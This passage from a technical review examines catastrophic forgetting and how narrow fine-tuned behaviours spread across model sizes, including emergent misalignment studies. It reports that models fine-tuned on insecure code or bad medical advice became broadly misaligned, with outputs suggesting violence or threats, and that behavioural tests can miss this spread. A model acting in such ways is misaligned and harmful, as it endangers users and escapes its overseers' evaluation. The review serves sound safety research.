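| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

When tasks A and B require similar answers, training on B damages performance on A most when their inputs partly overlap. If the inputs are unrelated, training on B doesn't affect A, and if the inputs and answers are identical, the model has nothing new to learn. With partial overlap, the model still has something to learn about B, and learning it changes the model's output on A. When the answers conflict, the damage keeps growing as overlap increases.

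Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found this peak in real networks. They trained a network on one pair of categories, then on blends of those images with images from a dissimilar task, with the labels mixed in the same proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

The similarity between tasks also depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, a later task about objects hurt the object categories more than the animal ones. The team suggests that the first network's training didn't require it to represent animals and objects differently, so even animals were similar enough to interfere. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network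 to represent unfamiliar images differently, could reduce forgetting.

This makes the 2022 measurements harder to interpret. In the table, lowering the overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 reduces the damage if the answers conflict but increases it if they agree. Neither column quite fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, because each task had its own output layer. Extending the linear model to that case adds another factor, the similarity between the two output layers, which trace overlap does not measure.

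The evidence for large pretrained models is also only correlational. Pretraining and size change many things besides overlap, and Ramasesh and colleagues did not vary overlap in a pretrained model while keeping its size fixed. They describe overlap as a partial explanation. They did not measure it in their language models, so it is unknown whether it fell with size in those models.

### Width and lazy training

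A wider layer has more units, so its features can point in more directions. Two random vectors in *N* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*N*, which is about 0.03 for a width of 32 and 0.0005 for a width of 2,048. Trained features are not random, as the overlap of 0.466 shows, but this calculation gives one reason to expect less interference in wide networks.

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues tested how width affects forgetting in image networks trained from scratch. One network learned to read handwritten digits at five successive angles of rotation. Widening its layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. Another learned CIFAR-100 in 20 stages, and making it eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly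 better, so weaker initial learning doesn't explain their reduced forgetting.

These gains are moderate given the large increases in size, and they came only from added width. Among networks with similar numbers of parameters, wide, shallow ones forgot less than narrow, deep ones.

| Data | Layers | Width | Parameters | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 8 | 128 units | 217,000 | 35.4 |
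| Rotated digits | 2 | 256 units | 269,000 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 3 times the base width | 3.58 million | 36.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 8 times the base width | 3.72 million | 29.4 |

In the 2022 study, ResNets trained from scratch gained nothing from size, but they differed in depth and not in width, so that result is consistent with this one. However, width cannot explain why the pretrained ResNets forgot less as they got deeper.

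Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that capacity alone can't explain the effect of width either. They compare a plain linear model with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear step, so both can represent the same functions. For some pairs of tasks, the two-layer network forgets while the linear model doesn't. This can happen when the two tasks' inputs are at right angles but the first layer maps them to overlapping hidden vectors. Training on the new task then changes the shared output weights, which disturbs the network's outputs on the old task. A very narrow hidden layer makes such overlap hard to avoid.

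One proposed explanation for why wider networks forget less is lazy training, in which a network fits new data while its features barely change. Suppose the output is a sum over *N* units divided by √*N*. If the units all shift in helpful directions, each needs to change by only about 1/√*N* to move the output by a fixed amount. In a network 100 times as wide, each unit moves a tenth as far. The increase in the old task's loss can't exceed the distance the weights move multiplied by the steepest slope of that loss within that distance. A shorter move therefore lowers the limit on forgetting.

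Mirzadeh and colleagues confirmed that the weights of wider networks moved less, relative to their size. Their other two explanations are that the gradients for different tasks were closer to perpendicular and that more of the gradients' entries were near zero. Since all three changed together with width, the experiments can't show which of them reduced forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, distance in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, so it may not be the best candidate. Laziness also doesn't remove interference altogether, because a completely lazy network behaves like a linear model with fixed features and still forgets if those features overlap.

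Other experiments found little or no benefit from width. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu widened three kinds of image network until each had about ten times as many parameters, and forgetting hardly changed. They trained each network for about 30 passes through the data, enough to fit it perfectly, while Mirzadeh and colleagues used five. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that weights still moved a lot in networks wider than those used in practice, and concluded that practical networks are not wide enough for lazy training to protect them from forgetting.

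*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It compares the same networks widened under two sets of scaling rules. Under the first, the output is a sum divided by √*N*, so wider networks become lazier. Under the second, the sum is divided by γ₀*N* and the learning rate rises to compensate. Each unit then moves by an amount that depends on γ₀ but not on width, so γ₀ controls how much the features learn, from almost nothing near 0 to a great deal at 1.

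Width reduced forgetting under the first set of rules, but not under the second with γ₀ at 1. This was true of both a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a simpler network on handwritten digits. Graldi and colleagues measured forgetting as a relative loss, so higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the result. They conclude that width helps only when it makes training lazier. They also repeated the 2023 experiment and found that longer training and higher learning rates made training less lazy, which would explain why the benefit of width disappeared with longer training.

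When the ResNet learned all of CIFAR-10 at once, lazier training, meaning less feature learning, always gave higher error. When it learned the categories in stages, final performance was best at a γ₀ of about 0.1, roughly the same value at every width. Above that value, forgetting rose sharply and extra width did not help. Strong feature learning helped only when successive tasks were very similar.

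All of these networks were small and started from random weights, and Mirzadeh et al. and Graldi et al. both trained them with plain stochastic gradient descent. Language model training usually uses Adam, which can move every weight by almost the full learning rate at each step. A unit that sums *N* inputs of size 1 can change by as much as η*N* in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that limit is 0.1 for 1,000 inputs and 0.5 for 5,000. So at the same learning rate, a wider model might be less lazy than a narrow one.

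This could help explain why the largest Pythia model forgot more than the smallest at higher learning rates. It might also have contributed to the heavy forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' largest model. To check, researchers would have to measure how far the features moved at each model size.

### Flat minima

Once a network has learned the old task well, moving the weights a distance *d* in a direction with curvature *h* raises that task's loss by about *hd*²/2. If *d* is 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.05 when *h* is 10 and by about 0.5 when *h* is 100. A flat minimum is a solution where the curvature is low in every direction, so training on the new task can move the weights further before the old task's loss rises much.

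*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) tested this by fine-tuning pretrained models that had reached either flat or sharp minima. Each model learned to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, then learned one of four other image tasks, such as recognizing clothing or house numbers. Models that started from flat minima forgot less. The flatness of the MNIST solution mattered more than the flatness of the pretrained starting point, which makes sense because MNIST was the task the model could forget.

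Flatness could explain an effect of size only if larger models reached flatter minima. The digit experiment compared flat and sharp starting points but did not vary model size. Larger models might even reach sharper minima, since they are often pretrained with the low learning rates that Rofin and colleagues link to sharpness.

Flatness is also hard to compare between models. Suppose a network's output is *vwx*, where *v* and *w* are weights, the input *x* is fixed at 1 and the correct output is 1. The weights *v* = *w* = 1 and *v* = 10, *w* = 0.1 give the same function, but the greatest curvature of half the squared error is *v*² + *w*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Two models can therefore behave identically but differ greatly in measured sharpness because their weights are scaled differently. Models of different sizes usually differ in this scaling too, so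 lower measured sharpness in the larger model might not mean it is more robust.

### Separate units for separate data

A larger network might also avoid interference by using different units for new data and leaving the ones that handle the old data unchanged. Harwani and Zheng looked for this in the small image networks they trained first on random labels and then mostly on correct ones. They identified the 1%, 5% or 10% of units that responded most strongly to the random-label data at the end of the first stage. They did the same for the correctly labelled data at the end of the second stage, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of units in both groups by the number in at least one.

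For example, if a layer has 100 units and five of the ten most active are the same in both stages, the overlap score is 5/15, or 0.33. Two random sets of ten units would score about 0.05. As the networks grew, the overlap generally fell, and early training did less harm to later learning. At the strictest thresholds the pattern was less reliable, and overlap sometimes rose again in the largest networks.

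This is harm to later learning, whereas forgetting is the loss of earlier learning. If separate units protected old knowledge, the largest networks should have remembered more of the first set of random labels, but networks of every size had low accuracy on them by the end. That isn't decisive evidence against the idea, because every fourth update in the second stage used a new set of random labels, which may have overwritten the first.

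Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, but did not measure the units in these models. Some models spent the first half of training on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them then trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that started with something other than English ended with a higher loss on English text than the models that started with English.

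Harwani and Zheng take this as evidence that early training does lasting harm when a model's capacity is limited. But the models that started with English saw about 2.3 times as much English in total, which could account for much of the difference. Capacity also may not have been the limit, since the largest model trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether separate units protect large language models.

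### Competition between common and rare tasks

Huang and colleagues explain why small networks forgot a rare task between its appearances. In their theory, each task consists of features of different strengths, and a feature's utility is its strength multiplied by how often its task appears. A network of width *N* ends up keeping the *N* features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1% and has a single feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility, its strength times its task's share of the data, is 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth has 0.0099. A network with nine units will therefore use all of them for the common task, while one with ten will also learn the rare task. If the rare task appears half as often, the network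 needs 15 units to learn it.

The narrow network could represent the rare task, and each example of that task moves a unit toward doing so. Training on the common task then reverses the change, because using the unit for the common task reduces the overall loss by more. Huang and colleagues describe this as a cycle of updating and forgetting.

Width also weakens the updates that overwrite learned features. In the theory, a task's gradient depends only on the part of the task that the network's features don't yet capture. The upper limit on the gradient's size is proportional to the square root of that remainder, so if a wide network reduces the remainder a hundredfold, the limit falls tenfold. The rare task's features can then survive until the task next appears. Adam might partly undo this by enlarging small, steady gradients, but the networks in these experiments were trained with Adam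 and still behaved as the theory predicts.

Huang and colleagues' language models followed the same pattern. The two invented tasks were comparing pairs of tokens according to a hidden order and modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The larger models gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the rules rather than only memorizing examples. When the team grouped the same total number of examples into bunches with longer gaps between them, the models learned the comparison task less well.

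In the units most important for the comparison task, the team then measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would best teach the task. It averaged 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the larger model had little or no interference in these units.

An average cosine of 0.10 isn't a sign of harm, because a positive cosine means that an update on ordinary text would slightly help the task. The variation is stronger evidence than the average, because the effect of ordinary text on the task varied much more in the small model. Some of that difference is expected, since random directions are closer to right angles in a larger space. This could be a real benefit of size, but it wouldn't require the model to learn anything special.

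The theory also doesn't carry over directly to sequential fine-tuning. Once the old data stops appearing, its frequency is zero, so its features have no utility and the ranking gives no basis for expecting a network of any width to keep them. Weak gradients could still protect the old task. If a large pretrained model already handles most of the new data well, it has less to learn and might disturb its other features less. Replay would help because even a small share of old data gives the old features some utility again.

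### Evidence from language models above 1 billion parameters

Few of these studies looked inside a large language model.

| Mechanism | Models in which researchers measured it | Language models above 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between features | Image classifiers with up to 86.7 million parameters | None |
| Lazy training | Small image networks trained from scratch | None |
| Flat minima | Image networks, and saved copies of language models | A proxy for sharpness in a 3-billion-parameter model, but no comparison of sizes |
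| Separate units | Small image networks | None |
| Competition between tasks | Small artificial networks and language models | Learning of rare tasks at 4 billion parameters, with gradients compared only up to 1 billion |

Spare capacity is a possible sixth mechanism, and it overlaps with the last one in the table. Marek and colleagues tested it mostly in models with under 50 million parameters. Huang and colleagues studied it most extensively, but they did not test models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as many released models are.

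None of these experiments measured any of the mechanisms across several sizes of large language model during sequential fine-tuning. They make it plausible that size reduces interference, but a developer can't use them to estimate by how much. The advantage might also disappear if the learning rate makes the larger model's features change more.

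## Whether remembering old tasks means a new behaviour stays separate

Even if larger models suffer less interference between tasks, they may not confine new behaviour better, because a narrow behaviour can spread without the model losing any skill. Greater size could plausibly reduce or increase this spread.

### The argument for separation

On the separation view, a large model has enough room to store a narrow behaviour apart from everything else. Two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If training on insecure code moves the weights in one direction and the model's honesty depends on other directions, the training should leave its honesty intact. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) rejects a similar argument about fine-tuning and safety in general, which it describes as the prevailing one.

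Trace overlap between image categories fell as pretrained classifiers grew, and Huang and colleagues found that ordinary text interfered less with a rare task in a larger language model. A larger model should therefore be better able to learn "write insecure code when someone asks for code" in features that other prompts barely use.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* objects that right angles at the start of training may not last. It argues that safety behaviour depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply, and that the curvature of the new task's loss steers training towards them. Suppose the weights accelerate in one of these directions at a constant rate *a*. After time *t*, they have moved *at*²/2. If the curvature there is *h*, the damage is *h*(*at*²/2)²/2, or *ha*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This simplified calculation reproduces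 the paper's main result, that the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model would be safer only if it had a lower *a* or *h*.

### The argument for spread

The spread view starts from the proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in other conversations too.

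Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, though they think it is somewhat too strong. A made-up example shows why this would make a new behaviour spread. Suppose a model starts 98.9% confident that the Assistant is careful, 1% that it is malicious, and 0.1% that it is careful except when writing code. The careful character writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two do so 50% of the time. After two examples of insecure code, the probabilities are about 3%, 88% and 9%. More examples would rule out the careful character, but the malicious one would stay ten times as likely as the one that is careless only with code, because both are equally likely to write insecure code.

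Marks and colleagues leave open how their account depends on scale, but the argument can be extended to model size. A small model might have separate, crude features for bad code, bad medical advice and hostile conversation, while a large one might have a general feature for malice that applies to all three. Adjusting that general feature would be an easy way to fit the narrow data, and it would change behaviour everywhere.

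In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data changes a model's whole character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no such difference. The harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken with distance from the training data, which gives some support to the view that a new behaviour stays separate. But all their models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and they did not test whether size changes how quickly the behaviour weakens.

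### Keeping a skill and changing a default

Suppose a model gives a bad response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)), where *b* measures its tendency to do so. It responds badly 1% of the time when *b* is −4.6 and 90% of the time when *b* is 2.2, although its ability to write good and bad answers is the same at both values. If *b* starts at −4.6 and training raises it by 6.8 on coding prompts and by 2 on all others, bad responses rise from 1% to 90% on coding prompts and to about 7% on the others. A test that doesn't allow such responses would show no change.

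This is why Thede and colleagues score what a model does by default separately from what it can do. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives an example from inside the model. It found that fine-tuning on harmless data left the representation of safety in place but disrupted routing, its term for the later step that determines whether this representation leads to a refusal. Such a model might still classify a request as dangerous when asked, but answer it anyway.

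The paper also reports that safety training makes this part of the loss flatter, which seems to conflict with the sharp curvature reported in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The two papers may measure curvature differently. Until someone resolves this, neither gives a firm basis for predicting what happens as models grow.

### Lost skills that a different prompt restores

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made a related distinction in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). A language model has to infer the task from each prompt. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, the paper found that fine-tuning skews this inference rather than erasing capabilities. A model fine-tuned on one task may treat other prompts as examples of that task. Palit, Draye and colleagues note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that some of the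 lost skill can return with a different prompt.

A high score can mislead as well as a low one, because it doesn't prove that the model's default behaviour is unchanged. Benchmarks usually come with clear instructions and a fixed format, which may be enough to make the model do the old task even though a casual question from a user might not be.

Later work supports the idea that much forgetting is a loss of access to knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The paper argues that knowledge is unlikely to disappear so fast, and its recovery tests suggested that the knowledge was still there.

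Palit and colleagues found a case in which forgetting partly reversed. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined. They attribute this to a component shared by the representations of all the facts. Early fine-tuning moved every representation in the same direction, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Once the model had learned the new facts, further training reversed most of this shift, but small changes to the representations of individual facts kept accumulating.

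### Low overlap and a shared trait

A common shift of this kind could also carry a narrow behaviour to unrelated prompts, even when the prompts have little else in common. In the linear model of interference, suppose the features of every prompt include a part of strength α that is present whenever the model answers as an assistant. Coding prompts also share a part of strength β, and the rest is specific to each prompt. If every training example is a coding prompt and pushes the output in the same direction, coding prompts move in proportion to α + β and unrelated prompts in proportion to α. The prompt-specific parts mostly cancel out. Spread, as a fraction of the narrow effect, is therefore about

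α / (α + β)

If α and β are both 0.05, an unrelated prompt moves half as far as the coding prompts do, even though its cosine with a coding prompt is only 0.05. If β is 0.5 instead, the unrelated prompt moves only 9% as far. This fraction depends on the ratio of the shared assistant part to the part specific to coding, and a wider model does not necessarily make that ratio smaller.

The image experiments provide little evidence about this ratio, because an image classifier has nothing like a character that affects every answer. Trace overlap might still be useful if researchers applied it to the narrow training prompts and a broad set of ordinary ones, at several model sizes.

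### How an average can hide a large change

KL divergence seems a natural way to detect a change in default behaviour, since it doesn't depend on choosing the right exam. But an average over all prompts can hide a severe change on a few of them. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the chance of a bad response rises from 1% to 90%, and nothing else changes. Treating each response as either bad or acceptable, the KL divergence of the new model from the old on the affected prompts is

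0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

Averaged over all prompts, it is only about 0.04. A different change gives the same average.

| Change in the chance of a bad response | Prompts affected | KL on those prompts (nats) | Average KL (nats) | Bad responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 90% | 1% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| From 1% to 4.8% | All | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.8% |

Average KL can't distinguish perfect separation, shown in the first row, from complete spread, shown in the second. Measuring KL only on the training prompts, as *RL's Razor* did, would reveal the large change in the first row but not whether anything else had changed. Researchers would have to report KL separately for training prompts, similar prompts and unrelated prompts to tell the two cases apart.

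A skills benchmark might miss both changes. In the first case, its score would not change if it contained none of the affected prompts. Even if the benchmark were a random sample of 1,000 prompts, only about ten would be affected. The score would then fall by about 0.9 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a model that scores 80%.

### The order of training

Retention also depends on what the model learned first. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on pairs of tasks in both orders. One task in each pair tested a capability, such as answering science questions (ARC) or common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). The other concerned safety or bias: answering questions that test for social stereotypes (BBQ), judging whether a statement is toxic (ToxiGen), or replying gracefully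 to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). Every task had 2,261 examples.

| Capability task | Safety task | Points lost on the capability task when it came first | Points lost on the safety task when it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
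| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, including the three not shown here. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks. This matters because companies often fine-tune models that another developer has already made safe.

Some of the difference comes from measuring losses in absolute points. CommonsenseQA 2.0 consists of yes-or-no questions, and the model started at 61%, so it had only 11 points above chance to lose. It lost 84% of that margin when ToxiGen training followed. In the reverse order, ToxiGen lost 92% of its margin above chance, so the two losses were nearly equal as shares. With BBQ, the comparison reverses, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 lost the larger share. The asymmetry between ARC and BBQ is much too large to explain this way.

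Ung and colleagues suggest that the model forgets safety tasks more easily because it settles into sharper minima when it learns them. Across the six tasks, sharpness explained 85% of the variation in forgetting. SaFeRDialogues fits this pattern, since its minimum was flatter than those of the other two safety tasks and the model forgot little of it. But six tasks are too few to show that sharpness caused the forgetting. Retraining on 5% of the safety data restored most of the lost performance, which suggests that here too the model had kept much of what it learned but could not access it.

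Losses also varied by group. After training on ToxiGen and then CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on statements about Muslims, the worst-affected group, fell 10 points more than the average.

The study is less informative about dispositions than its title implies. Labelling a statement as toxic is a skill, and BBQ partly tests reasoning. Neither task measures whether a model would refuse a harmful request or treat people fairly in conversation. The study also tested only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models keep their safety tuning better. But it does show that the same model can retain one kind of training well and another badly. Retention is therefore not a single property, and we can't infer from it that a new behaviour stays separate.

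### Whether training finds the separate solution

A model may have the capacity to keep a new behaviour separate and still not learn it that way. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, a research post, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a chat model on bad medical advice, using a KL penalty to limit changes to its behaviour on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions, so separation was possible. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

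The general solution fitted the medical data better with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances damaged it less. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the later conference paper, also calls it more stable and more efficient. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers tentatively suggested that this is because a narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and cross-entropy heavily penalises the occasional mistake.

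For example, suppose a generally misaligned model assigns a probability of 60% to each bad answer in the training data. Its loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A narrow model assigns the bad answer 70% when it recognizes the question as medical, but only 0.1% when it doesn't. If it fails to recognize 5% of medical questions, its average loss is about 0.68, even though it gives the bad answer a higher probability on average. If it misses only 0.5%, its loss falls to about 0.39, which is lower than the general model's.

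If this explanation is right, a larger model could be better at keeping the new behaviour separate, because it might recognize the subject more reliably. A reader objected that models already recognize medical questions easily, so such mistakes should be rare. The researchers had not tested the explanation.

The post also shows that a behavioural test can miss this spread. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for the test to detect it.

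### Opposite predictions about size

The two views lead to different predictions for models of different sizes that learn the same narrow behaviour equally well. Suppose every model learns to give bad advice on 60% of medical questions it has not seen before. Researchers would then measure how much more often each model behaves badly on unrelated prompts than it did before training.

| | Separation view | Spread view |
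|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour on unrelated prompts as models grow | Falls | Rises |
| The ratio α/(α + β) as models grow | Falls, because features for the subject become more distinct | Rises, because features for general traits become more influential |
| Models that keep the most old skills | Show the least spread | May show the most |

Comparisons between model sizes must match how much each model has learned from the narrow data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not much reduce misalignment at the same training loss. If a larger model learns more from the same dataset, it could therefore show more spread for that reason alone, and this could be mistaken for support for the spread view.

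Differences in general ability could also distort the result. After fine-tuning, a small model may produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for malice, or that are too incoherent to count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore reports capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. This comparison matters because ordinary forgetting can weaken refusals even when the harmful behaviour has not spread.

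The spread of a new behaviour to other subjects also need not consistently rise or fall with model size. A medium-sized model might have general traits that a small one lacks, but not yet be able to restrict a new behaviour reliably to one subject. If a much larger model could do that, spread would first rise with size and then fall, and a study covering only part of the range could find just the rise or just the fall.

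## How far narrow fine-tuned behaviours spread and persist at different model sizes

Results conflict on whether a narrow behaviour spreads further in a larger model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared 13 models and found more spread in the larger ones, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight and found no clear relationship with size. Results also conflict within single model families. There is less evidence on persistence, and it comes from only a few models. It suggests that safety training may be easier to undo in a larger model and that some hidden behaviours may be harder to remove.

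### The original insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

The controls suggest that flawed code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a copy trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions. The misaligned model also differed from a jailbroken one, which accepts harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the misaligned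 model could still refuse such requests while behaving badly in open-ended conversation.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend so much on the choice of questions. There were hints in the original study that larger models were more susceptible, but eight questions per model gave it little statistical power to test this.

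### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They used LoRA to train one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentences, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

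Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each answer from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured spread as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, which removes any harm caused by fine-tuning on code itself. The table shows the open models with a statistically significant difference in at least one of two runs. Asterisks mark differences that were not significant.

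| Model | Total parameters | Points lost, first run | Points lost, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34* | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |

The other seven open models, with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, showed no significant spread in either run. GPT-4o lost 2.38 points. OpenAI has not published its size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and spread was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment appears consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters.

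The individual results make that threshold look less firm. Llama-3.1-70B lost an average of 1.5 points over its two runs, while Qwen3-235B lost only 1.1. Llama fails the consistency test only because one of its runs was not statistically significant. The order of the models by size would also change if only the parameters used for each token were counted. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each use fewer than 70 billion per token, so Llama-3.1-70B would be the largest of the three, but its effect falls between the other two.

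Size also can't explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models, which have the same number of parameters. The chat version lost an average of 3.7 points, while the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, lost 1.8. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment before fine-tuning lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60), even after controlling for size.

The learning rate could also produce the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each model using rules of thumb, which may have given the largest models too high a rate. When they cut GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default, its loss of alignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Proportionally, that reduction is about as large as the difference between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

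Training on reckless medical advice gave an even stronger correlation with size (0.90 across 12 models) but no threshold. All 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same sentences, probably because sentences about harm and safety are close in subject to medical advice. A small model that shows no spread after training on insecure code can therefore still show it after training on another dataset.

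### Eight models trained with the same settings

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, with the same learning rate and LoRA settings throughout, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the training data's subject. If a model misbehaves at rate *b* before fine-tuning and rate *a* afterwards, its spread score is (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, or half the greatest possible increase.

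The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points, and capability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Parameters | Spread score | Change in share of coherent answers | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
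| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |

The most and least affected models are both mid-sized, and the rank correlation between size and spread is only about −0.12. Control copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no spread, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour.

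Even with the same training settings, the models may not have learned the narrow behaviour equally well, and the ranking isn't adjusted for this. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may reflect this problem. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, LoRA didn't change the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. The training converged, but it may have had little effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

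The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The benchmark's largest model has 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion. Among their smaller models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused little consistent spread.

The benchmark also shows that a short test can miss spread to other behaviours. On the eight questions from the original experiment, the average misalignment rate after training on insecure code rounded to zero. But the same models had become more discriminatory, with a spread score of 0.18 for discrimination.

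### Different sizes within one family

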